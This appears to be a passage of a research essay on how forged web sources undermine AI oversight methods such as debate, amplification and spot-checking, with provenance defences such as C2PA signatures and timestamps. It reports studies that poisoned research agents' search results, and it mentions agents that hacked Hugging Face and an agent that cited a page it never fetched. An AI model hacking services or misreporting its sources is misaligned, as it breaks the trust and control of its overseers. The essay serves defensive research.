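A single untrusted prover can convince a verifier with limited computing time of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle, so a second debater isn't needed. But the proof rewrites the problem as a statement about polynomials and checks it at a random point, which usually doesn't correspond to any question a person could understand. If part of the problem is whether a reasonable reader would find a contract clear, nobody can say what the answer would be at such a point.

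A result relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The single-prover result does not relativise, but adding a second, competing prover restores the full power of the method. This is one of the main theoretical arguments for debate. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, holds that a result of this kind must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

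A proof that relativises holds for every oracle, because it uses nothing about the oracle except its answers. This lets the debate theorems cover human judgement, which nobody knows how to formalise. But the theorems also hold for an oracle that repeats claims from forged pages, so they give no protection against forgery.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to the single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. They give the web as an example of an oracle and look for conditions under which one untrusted AI can prove to a judge that it carried out a plan correctly. No method can do this for every plan, because if the result depends on every lookup being right, the judge has to check every lookup. They therefore consider only plans that still work when some answers are wrong.

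Suppose a plan makes ℓ lookups. Chen and colleagues list the queries and answers as

Q = ((x₁, y₁), …, (x_ℓ, y_ℓ)), where yᵢ = O(xᵢ).

The plan is ε-robust if changing any share of the entries in this list up to ε never changes the final result. With 1,000 lookups and ε = 0.05, someone could alter the 50 most damaging answers without changing the result. If one wrong answer leads the plan to make different lookups later, only the original change counts towards the 50.

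This condition is demanding because it has to hold for every question the plan might face. A simple majority of 1,000 sources meets it when the sources split 600 to 400, but not when they split 510 to 490.

For a robust plan, the judge can rely on spot checks:

1. The AI carries out the plan and records every lookup and answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
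2. The AI proves, using a standard cryptographic method, that it has a record matching the fingerprint and that the plan gives the claimed result with those answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them. The judge repeats those lookups and rejects the result if any answer differs.

At ε = 0.05, the judge repeats 40 lookups. If more than 5% of the recorded answers were made up, the chance that all 40 would pass is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If 5% or fewer were made up, they can't affect the result, because the plan is robust.

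These checks catch an AI that misreports the web, but they don't catch false web pages. Chen and colleagues call Q the "true" list, but they define a true answer as the one the oracle returned. When the judge repeats the passport lookup as a spot check, the same forged page comes up and the entry passes.

Robustness can still help, for a separate reason that follows from its definition. Suppose the plan is 5%-robust with an ideal oracle that always returns the truth. If the real web gives false answers to at most 3% of the plan's lookups, the plan's result is the same as it would have been with the truth. But those false answers use up part of the plan's tolerance. If the list of lookups is fixed in advance, the AI can misreport only another 2% before the result is at risk, so the judge should repeat 100 lookups instead of 40.

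So a robust plan can withstand forgery as long as somebody can put a limit on the share of false answers among the lookups it makes. A limit for the web as a whole is not enough, because a forger may have targeted those lookups.

Chen and colleagues suggest making plans robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for human raters, whose mistakes are partly independent, but much less well for searches. Ten differently worded searches about expedited passports may all return results from the same forty pages, and if those pages are wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

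Their second method doesn't require a robust plan. It applies when the oracle can be written as a low-degree polynomial, and any fixed database can be converted into this form. The judge then needs only one query, at a random point, to check all of the AI's lookups together. Somebody trustworthy would have to convert the whole database and answer queries about points between its entries, which is conceivable for a closed corpus but not for a web that changes every minute. The conversion also preserves any falsehoods in the database.

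### Letting the opponent reject some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by AISI researchers, addresses the similar problem of human judges who make systematic errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The debate theorems include both human judgement and search results in the oracle, so the same approach could in principle apply to forged pages.

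One proposal adds a rule to debate. Before the debate starts, the debater who disputes the claim chooses up to a share ε of all queries and may overwrite their answers with anything it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the debater making the claim can win only with an argument that would hold up no matter which answers, up to that share, were wrong.

With this rule, Alice would no longer need to prove that the passport pages are forged. She could strike out the lookup, and Bob would have to make his case without it. No other protocol discussed here lets a debater act on a suspicion it can't prove.

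The chosen set of queries is too large to write down, so the researchers suggest using a frozen copy of the disputing debater instead. The judge can ask the copy whether it would reject a given query, and can test it on a random sample of queries to check that it doesn't reject too many.

It is hard to decide what ε is a share of. One option is the questions people ordinarily ask. If ε is one in a thousand, questions about expedited passports are much rarer than that, so a forger could falsify every page on the subject without breaking the assumption. Alice could also reject every answer on the subject. That would protect the judge from the forgery, but Bob could no longer win even if the passport really did take two weeks. A commenter on the proposal makes the same objection with a mathematical example, in which the disputing debater rejects every answer relevant to the question.

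The other option is to count the queries that the judge receives in actual debates, which weights narrow subjects by how often they come up. If a fifth of the final queries in debates about Bali concern passports, Alice can't reject all of them with an ε of one in a thousand. But the forged pages then make the oracle wrong on up to a fifth of the queries, so the assumption fails. The researchers warn that trained debaters might steer towards the unusual questions on which people are wrong. Debaters that win by citing forged pages would steer towards them in the same way.

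Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. The reply suggests that developers could have experts investigate a sample of questions at great expense, or raise ε until debate stops producing useful answers and then lower it slightly. The second approach shows how much error debate can tolerate, but not how much there is. The first could work for web sources if the investigators have some way to find the truth other than reading more web pages.

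### The safety case, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

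The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, which it works on for perhaps 12 hours before returning something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. During training and use, debates determine whether the agent's answers and actions earn a reward.

Because nobody knows the truth, Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with the result of the full tree of arguments and counterarguments, with a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. This tree would be far too large to work through. The table lists the premises in order, with the second split in two.

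| Premise | Proposed support | Effect of a false source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both debaters play close to their best | Training has levelled off, and neither model is holding back good moves | None, since debaters can play well with false evidence |
| 2a. The agent's answers nearly match those of the full tree | A mathematical proof | None, if the full tree uses the same source |
| 2b. The full tree's answers are mostly true | Theory, trial debates and attempts to find flaws | The premise can fail |
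| 3. The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on the agent's new work | Training can reward answers based on new false sources |
| 4. The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | Limits on what the agent can do, and an estimate of how many errors to expect | One source can cause many errors |

Premise 2b assumes good input. Buhl and colleagues break the premise into further claims, one of which is that the inputs to the full tree, meaning the simulated judges' verdicts, are accurate. This requires that human judges have limited systematic error about reality and that the simulation match them closely. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out over training.

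They have in mind errors that come from human biases and emotions. A forged source has the same effect, because every careful judge who reads it makes the same mistake. They suggest running test debates in fields such as mathematics, where experimenters can compare the verdicts with known answers. These tests would probably miss the problem of forged sources, because a mathematical proof can be checked without trusting its source. Judges could do very well in mathematics and still believe a fabricated study.

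Earlier experiments may also overstate how well human judges will do in future. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that simple oversight methods probably succeeded in earlier studies partly because the human evaluators knew things that the models didn't. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. A judge's own knowledge is also one of the few defences against a forged page that neither debater questions.

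Premise 2b also depends on stability, which means that small changes in the input probabilities don't change the final result. This is close to the Lipschitz condition. The sketch is based on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. When a question is unstable, the protocol gives no answer. That is a safe way to fail, but it depends on the question being sensitive to small changes. If a forged source moves an input all the way from no to yes, the protocol may be stable around the false answer, which is the same weakness the Lipschitz condition has.

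In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI expects most real computations to have at least one point where a mistake makes the whole result wrong. It hopes to show that accidental mistakes at such points do less damage than deliberate ones. That result may not cover forgeries, which are deliberate even though neither debater made them.

Prover-estimator debate gets its stability from several independent pieces of evidence for a claim. The agenda lists testing for independence as an unsolved problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that debate may not work at all without a good way to combine correlated evidence. They are mainly concerned with research produced by AI agents, whose mistakes may be correlated because the agents share weights and training data. The same problem arises when several web pages take their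 information from a single source.

Correlation also weakens premise 4. Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions the agent could take in one session at a given error rate, and compare this with the number needed for serious sabotage. They reset the datacentre so that errors don't build up across sessions. But a false document in the agent's library remains after the reset and can cause the same error in every session.

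As a further safeguard, the developer accepts a finished paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false claim, all five out of five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. But the chance could stay close to 20% if all five rely on the same forged source.

The sketch is still reasonable for the setting it describes. The agent is offline, so no outside AI can publish anything in response to its work. It can also run experiments, and a forged paper can't change their results. The three threats that Buhl and colleagues consider are false research, malicious code and the agent's escape. All three start with the agent, which is a fair focus for an offline datacentre, apart from any false material already in the library. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input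 to be one of the hardest parts. For an agent that reads the live web, a developer would need an additional premise about outside sources, and the sketch proposes no evidence for one.

### Training on a sealed copy of the web

A developer might reply that debate is mainly a training method, and that training can use a closed corpus even if the finished system can't. OpenAI already does roughly this, training its frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company changed its systems after agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI describes the replacement as an "offline world", a cached version of the web where models can still learn to browse and search.

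OpenAI made this change to contain its models, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. It isn't trying to improve the quality of evidence, but a sealed copy of the web would still give debate the usual advantages of a closed corpus.

It would also let the developer plant forgeries and keep a list of them. The developer could then reward a debater for exposing a false source without relying on a judge to recognise it. This may be the most valuable advantage, since nobody has a reliable list of forgeries on the live web. This training would teach debaters to spot the kinds of forgery that the developer thought of.

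A sealed copy of the web can still contain false pages. Common Crawl has archived many pages from the Pravda network, and a cached web could easily include similar material. Sealing can even help a forgery that is already in the copy, because it excludes later corrections. However, a forger has to act before the copying date and guess which questions will come up, which makes forgery harder on obscure questions but not on predictable ones, such as whether a popular product is safe.

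The larger problem comes after training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. A traveller who asks such an agent about passports needs this month's waiting time, and a sealed copy from the spring may give an outdated figure. A developer could keep the corpus closed during use as well for questions about a novel, a proof or a piece of code, but it often won't contain the answers to questions about the current state of the world.

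Debaters trained in the sealed copy might also learn habits that are unsafe outside it. In a copy without planted forgeries, finding the same claim on several sites may usually be a good sign that it is true, and nothing a debater or judge writes can affect what a later search returns. Neither is reliable on the live web. The third premise of the safety case, that the system keeps training on its work during use, is meant to handle such changes. But if the system works on the live web, this training brings live pages back into the debates that decide its rewards.

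A developer could save the pages the agent read and hold the debate later, offline, but the saved pages would include any forgeries. Waiting a month might help, because somebody may have exposed the forgeries by then and the debaters could read the correction. The model would learn from the mistake, but only after the traveller had booked the flight.

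## How false lookups spread through amplification

In a debate, a forged page affects the question under discussion. In amplification, the model can learn the forged claim and then use it to answer other questions. Suppose again that an expedited passport takes ten weeks, but forged pages put it at two. Training might go like this:

1. Someone asks how long an expedited passport takes. The person doing the overseeing searches the web, finds a forged page and writes "two weeks". The model learns that answer.
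2. A later question is whether a traveller who leaves in four weeks can get a passport in time. The person asks the model for the waiting time, gets "two weeks" and writes "yes". The model learns that too.
3. A still later question is whether Bali is realistic for a trip next month. The person asks the model about the passport, gets "yes" and approves Bali.

Nobody has opened a web page since step 1, and the answer in step 3 doesn't mention a waiting time. Anyone who doubted that answer would have to think of passports, work back to the two-week wait and ask where that figure came from. The model can't supply the source, because it learned only the answers.

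This problem could not arise in the original experiments. In one of Christiano and colleagues' five tasks, the model receives a rule that shuffles 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. Repeatedly splitting the question in half reduces it to single shuffles, and a lookup for a single shuffle always returned the correct answer. Even so, accuracy fell slightly at each level of the tree, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below.

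The program that split the questions could also return a question mark when the sub-answers didn't fit together. For example, to find the distance between two points in a network, it got the first stop on the route from the model and then looked up whether that stop was next to the starting point. This check works because the lookup is reliable. If both answers came from the web, a forger could falsify them so that they fit together and passed the check.

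Training can carry corrections upwards as well as errors. Christiano and colleagues used each question-answer pair about ten times before replacing it with a newer one. If the forged pages disappear and the passport question comes up again, the model will learn "ten weeks", and the answers that depend on it can change in later rounds. This happens only while training continues and for questions that keep coming up.

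### Losing track of the source

Provenance is the record of who produced a document, when, and what changed afterwards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves as they work, uses "provenance loss" for cases where later components still have access to a claim but not to its source. A remark from a conversation may then look like an established fact. The survey recommends saving the source when the agent first stores the claim, because nobody can recover it later from the wording. It mainly discusses written memories, which have room for a source next to each claim, but ordinary amplification training has no place to record one.

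A developer could keep the training transcripts and teach the model to give a source with every answer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes something similar for research agents' reports, which would link each key claim to its evidence and leave any contradictions visible. But a model that answers from memory may name a source it never opened. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that compared how much rating agencies disagree about companies' environmental and social records. The widest disagreement in its data concerned Volkswagen, and its main conclusion relied on this figure. The agent cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the primary source, but its log shows it never fetched that page, and the origin of the numbers is unknown.

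### How errors add up

Suppose a question depends on 40 lookups, each of which returns a false answer with probability 0.05. Assume that the errors are independent and that a single false answer is enough to make the final answer wrong. The chance that all 40 are correct is then

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

To raise this to 95%, the error rate for each lookup would have to fall to about one in 780.

An obvious remedy is to consult three sources for each lookup and take the majority answer. For a yes-or-no fact, the majority is wrong if at least two of the three sources are. If the sources are independent, this happens with probability

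3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

and the chance that all 40 majorities are correct rises to about 75%.

Now suppose that, for half of the lookups, all three sources copied the same original. In those cases they are right or wrong together, so the majority is no better than one source. The average error rate is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.00725, or about 0.029, and the chance of getting all 40 lookups right drops to about 31%.

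| Sources per lookup | All 40 correct, independent sources | All 40 correct, shared origin half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 31% |
| 5 | 95% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36% |

If sources often share an origin, adding more of them hardly helps. Finding sources with different origins helps much more. With three sources per lookup, reducing the share of lookups whose sources share an origin from a half to a tenth would raise the chance of success from 31% to 63%.

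Whether half is realistic depends on the subject. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because their detector missed reworded copies and many articles' matches weren't in the sample. It could be higher still among the top search results for a single news event, since every copy matches the search about equally well.

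The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Many questions can still be answered correctly despite a few errors, including those that meet the robustness condition discussed earlier. Errors may also cluster. If all 40 lookups were always right or wrong together, the final answer would be right 95% of the time.

The calculation underestimates the risk from a deliberate forger because it uses an average error rate of 0.05. A forger needs to falsify only one of the 40 lookups and can choose the one with the fewest honest sources.

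### How the combining step changes the damage

A false answer at the bottom of the tree doesn't always change the answer at the top. Suppose the question is whether caffeine improves exam results, and the lookups return six genuine trials with effects of −0.10, −0.05, −0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations. Their mean and median are both zero. An outside AI then adds forged trials that each report an effect of 0.50.

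| Forged trials | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With two forgeries, the mean moves more than three times as far as the median. If the parent question is whether the effect is at least 0.10, using the mean gives a yes and using the median gives a no. Whoever works at the next level up receives only the yes or no, so they can't tell that two unusual trials decided the answer.

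The median is a good defence against forgeries only while they are a minority, because it then can't exceed the largest genuine effect. Once flooding makes them a majority, the median is whatever the forger reported, and the mean is closer to the truth.

A forger also doesn't need extreme results to move the median. Two forged trials at 0.05 would move it to 0.035, as far as two at 0.50 would, and would be much less likely to look suspicious. The median's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the reported size of each trial. Reviewers usually give larger trials more weight in a mean, which a forger can exploit. If the genuine trials had 40 participants each and the two forged trials at 0.50 reported 200 each, the mean weighted by participants would be 0.31.

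If the people whom the model imitates take averages without asking where the trials came from, the model will learn to do the same.

### What happens in research agents

Research agents are the closest practical example of amplification. They split a question into parts, search the web for each part and combine the results in a report, but they aren't normally trained on their own answers.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agent systems, each running on three different models. They wrote a false conclusion for each task and added documents supporting it to the agents' search results. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding up to four more never raised adoption above 61%.

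These forgeries were relatively easy for models to detect when asked about them directly. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all five of their checking models, which could search the web, had classified as misleading. But agents often accepted the same documents in the middle of a long task.

Adoption was 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived during it and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a falsehood early may find contrary evidence later. Amplification is more like the last case, because a sub-answer arrives when the parent is ready to combine answers, unless the parent asks further questions to check it.

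One of the two systems, WebThinker, splits tasks more finely and compresses what it reads. When the false documents were there from the start, it adopted their conclusion in 27.7% of reports, compared with 53.3% for the simpler system, DeerFlow. That suggests finer splitting can help, but WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow when the documents arrived at the end. Its advantage in the main comparison was also smallest with the most capable model, at 5 percentage points compared with 21 for the least capable.

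Telling DeerFlow to verify important claims reduced adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report worked better for some models, but with one model, the two defences together did worse than either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the forgery again and accept it.

Because the false documents in this study stated the final conclusion outright, the results show how readily agents accept a forgery, but not how far a false detail spreads through a chain of reasoning.

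In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested questions that need more than one lookup, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. They left the true source in a collection of Wikipedia passages and added up to eight reworded copies of a false answer. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right.

The copies worked mainly by keeping agents from finding the true source. They filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching sooner. When an agent did find the true source, it switched to the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because the true source is easier to find for easier questions. Yang and colleagues then trained agents to keep looking, which cut the share of overturned answers to around 30%. But one of these agents still answered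 only 17% of all questions correctly when there were eight copies. These were fairly small models that struggled even without copies, so stronger ones may do better.

Ordinary training also made the agents less likely to decline questions they lacked the evidence to answer. When Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for an answer, the untrained model declined 47% of the time. After training that rewarded only correct answers, it declined between 3% and 14% of the time. In an amplification tree, such a model would pass a guess upwards where Christiano and colleagues' program would have returned a question mark.

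A single fabricated search result can be enough to make a model accept a false claim. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted the false claim 88% of the time when one of ten results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) audited six agents step by step on 100 difficult questions. In the five whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier error. These low rates leave out false claims that an agent faithfully repeated from a forged page, because the audit counted a claim as an error only if it departed from the agent's sources. Even a rare error can do a lot of damage if it comes early. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred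 in the first third of the work.

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents favoured repeated information. Among the most relevant material, agents ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. A true figure that appears on only one page is therefore at a disadvantage even after an agent retrieves it.

Agents are good at recovering from errors they can detect. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a technical mistake, such as using the wrong tool, in 72% of its steps on a set of questions and still answered 63% of the questions correctly. A failed search usually produces an error message or nothing useful, so the agent tries again, but a search that returns a forged page looks successful. Contradictions between sources could warn the agent, but two research agents neglected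 them or relied too heavily on one source in 10 and 23 of 100 reports, respectively.

### Reliability and security amplification

Christiano has proposed two additions to amplification that might seem to solve this problem. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of one person working together. A copy might occasionally fail by chance, perhaps on one day in a million. Reliability amplification is the task of combining copies so that these rare failures don't affect the result. Other situations, such as a cleverly misleading argument, might make every copy fail. Security amplification is the task of making a group harder to attack in this way than any of its members.

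Christiano uses "failure" to mean that a copy stops honestly trying to help. A copy can believe a forged page and still be trying to help, so neither proposal was meant to address false facts, though the same methods could in principle be used against them.

One natural way to improve reliability is to have three copies vote. If each fails independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. But voting doesn't correct an error that all the copies share, and it can make that error more likely. If a forged page misleads each copy 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong 97% of the time. Christiano similarly points out that showing a misleading argument to ten copies only produces ten misled copies.

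Security amplification does address shared failures. The idea is to break a question into pieces so simple that no copy ever sees enough of a misleading argument to fall for it. Christiano tentatively measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who was picking questions at random, with no bad intent, would come up with Q. Common questions therefore have low complexity. He hopes that the simplest ones are all safe, and that every harder question can be split into simpler ones.

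Splitting up a long and subtle argument is a plausible defence against it, because doing so may destroy whatever made it persuasive. This doesn't work on "an expedited passport takes two weeks", which is already as simple as it can be. The question that prompts this claim is also ordinary, so a search for dangerous questions would not find it.

The way security amplification simplifies questions may even help a forger. In one of Christiano's examples, the sub-question of when an event happened could come from asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The sub-question is simpler partly because so many larger questions lead to it, but that also means one forged date could corrupt the answers to all of them.

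Repeated splitting also makes the system more dependent on outside sources. A person who knows French can translate a sentence, but people who each see only a fragment may need a dictionary. Christiano accepts that relying on external facts has risks as well as benefits, and hopes to keep that problem separate from training the agent. One way would be to train the model on which facts to look up, and have it look them up each time. A forged page could still cause a wrong answer, but the model would not learn the falsehood, and once the page was corrected, later lookups would return the right fact.

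### Adding an opponent

Suppose exactly one of the 40 lookups behind an answer is false. If the overseer rechecks ten at random, there is a 25% chance that the false one is among them. In debate, an opponent who knew which one was false would point to it, but basic amplification rewards nobody for finding it.

One advantage of having no opponent in amplification is that a copy asked only for the waiting time has no reason to prefer one figure over another. A debater defending Bali gains by finding a page that lists a two-week wait, whether or not the figure is accurate. But because the copy doesn't know what its answer is for, it also has less reason to be suspicious of a page from a company that sells trips to Bali.

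A developer could add a critic, a second model that sees the whole tree and earns a reward for finding false sub-answers. The critic should probably not be a copy of the model it criticises, since a copy may have learned the same false waiting time. The developer also needs a way to decide when the critic is right. Repeating the web search would return "two weeks" again, as it did for the judge in the oracle model. If a copy in the tree had correctly answered "ten weeks", a developer who relied on that search would reward the critic for calling the answer false.

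## Establishing where a document came from and when

Repeating a search can't expose the forged passport pages, but it would help the judge to know that one page came from the passport office and the others all appeared last month on sites that sell holidays. Provenance checks can establish who published a document, by what date it existed and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true. Matching a quote to a page can't establish that either.

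### Signing and checking a document

Most of these checks use hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string as a given file.

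Suppose the passport office publishes a PDF that gives the waiting time as ten weeks. It signs the file using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where files come from. C2PA calls the signed record a Content Credential. The office's software creates one as follows:

1. It computes the file's hash.
2. It writes a list of assertions about the file, such as who made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
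3. It ties the hash and the assertions together in a claim, and signs the claim with the office's private key, a secret number.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the office.
5. It embeds the whole package, known as a manifest, in the PDF.

The judge's software then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the claim. It uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority. If a forger has changed "ten" to "two", the hashes won't match. The forger could write a new manifest with the new hash, but couldn't sign it as the passport office. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification explains that trust in the result depends on the signer's identity.

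The C2PA provenance standard works best for photographs and video. For text, it covers only files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, according to Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). Developers are extending it to other text. WritersLogic's *c2pa-structured-text* (2026) puts a manifest (the signed provenance record) inside source code or markup, and Encypher's *c2pa-text* encodes one in plain text as invisible characters. But a sentence that a debater copies from a signed PDF has no signature of its own, so a quotation tool would need to keep the whole file and check the quote against it.

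C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, but adoption remains uneven. Adding C2PA credentials is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of forgery unless the publisher is known to sign everything. For images, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a watermark that survives copying links to a full record stored elsewhere.

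A valid signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not necessarily that the named signer approved the content. A thief with the passport office's key could sign anything in its name until the office noticed and revoked the certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that revocation often doesn't work. In one example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional.

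Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the checking tools detecting the change. Another image, from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. The underlying cryptography is sound, so a developer could still use ordinary digital signatures with stricter rules for checking them.

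Better engineering would not stop someone from putting a valid signature on a false document. The company that sells trips to Bali can sign all forty of its pages in its own name, and every signature will be valid. According to a C2PA (2025) white paper, credentials do not show whether the recorded information is true. The signatures would at least let the judge see that the forty pages have one origin and count them as one source, but a more careful forger would avoid this by signing each page under a different name.

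### Timestamps and public logs

To get a trusted timestamp, the owner of a document sends its hash to a third party called a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the document. Anyone who later has the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed by the signed time. C2PA guidance calls this "proof of existence".

A dishonest authority could still sign a false time. A public append-only log makes this much harder, because the log's operator regularly publishes one hash that depends on every entry so far. For four documents a, b, c and d, and a hash function H, that published value is

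R = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

To prove that document c is in the log, the document's owner supplies H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). Anyone can then recompute R from c and these two hashes. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a million documents needs about 20. If outsiders keep copies of old values of R, the operator can't quietly insert a document into last year's entries. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

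An early date makes it harder to forge evidence for a particular dispute. Suppose a debate starts in 2026, and Bob cites a caffeine trial whose report entered a log in 2021. An outside AI that forged the report to influence this debate would have had to write it five years earlier, without knowing the question or what this judge finds convincing. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, f was the chance that a suitable forgery exists. If requiring an early date cuts f from 0.9 to 0.1, the ratio for a supporting trial rises from 1.07 to about 2.9, and a judge who started at even odds moves to 75% instead of 52%.

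The benefit is smaller for predictable questions, since a company can guess years ahead that people will ask whether its product is safe. A forger can also hedge by inventing one trial that finds a benefit and another that doesn't, logging the hashes of both, and later publishing whichever is useful. A log that holds the documents themselves would show both trials, but a log of hashes wouldn't expose the trick, because a hash doesn't reveal what is in a document.

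### Web archives and older collections

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so a judge can see what a site was publishing on a given day and whether the text has changed. The judge should rely on the date the archive made its copy, because the publisher can put any date on the page itself.

Collections made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 offer extra protection, because almost nobody could produce convincing text in bulk before then. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2008, as Bestvater and colleagues note. An old document can still be false, since language models existed before ChatGPT and people forged documents and repeated myths without them.

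Pre-ChatGPT collections also go out of date. By December 2026, the newest document in one will be four years old. A caffeine trial from 2015 is as informative as ever, but the collection won't include this month's waiting time for a passport. It also won't include later corrections, so a paper that its journal retracted in 2024 will still look sound.

Newer snapshots are becoming patchier because many publishers fear that AI companies will use archives to get their articles without permission. BGR's *The Internet's Historical Archives Are In Danger, And AI Is To Blame* reports that 241 news sites in nine countries had told at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers not to crawl them, and 240 of those sites had also blocked Common Crawl. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) gives a later count that covers only local news sites in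 the United States. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Internet Archive.

Paid services such as ProQuest and LexisNexis still index much of this news, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026), so a developer who can pay for them can work around the gaps. For anyone relying on free archives, the gaps help forgers, because a newspaper with a reputation and a business to protect has a reason to block the archive, while someone publishing fabricated pages would want dated copies of them.

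### Registries and gatekeepers

A nearly complete registry can give Alice evidence, unavailable on the open web, that a trial Bob cites never took place. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, gives every trial a number and keeps a dated history of changes to its entry. Alice can check whether the number in Bob's report exists, whether the entry describes the same trial and whether the researchers created it before the trial began. If there is no entry, Bob should explain why, although small trials of coffee and exam results often go unregistered.

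A registry entry doesn't show that anyone ran the trial. The registry's staff check for obvious errors and omissions, but according to a notice on the site, a listing doesn't mean the government has evaluated the study. An Egyptian trial of ivermectin to treat COVID-19 had a registration number, and reviewers included its results in meta-analyses. In 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, noticed copied text in the trial's report. He then reported that its data appeared to include duplicated patients and patients who had died before the trial started. Research Square, the website that had posted the report, withdrew it.

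Journals add peer review, but reviewers usually see only the manuscript. In 2020 *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a COVID-19 study based on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere, because independent reviewers could not access the records. Carlisle (2021), an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted there. He found false data in 2% of the trials for which he had only the manuscript, and in 44% of those for which he also had a spreadsheet of individual patient data. The gap is partly because the journal sometimes asked for spreadsheets when a trial already looked suspicious. Even so, it suggests that false data can fairly easily get past reviewers who see only the manuscript.

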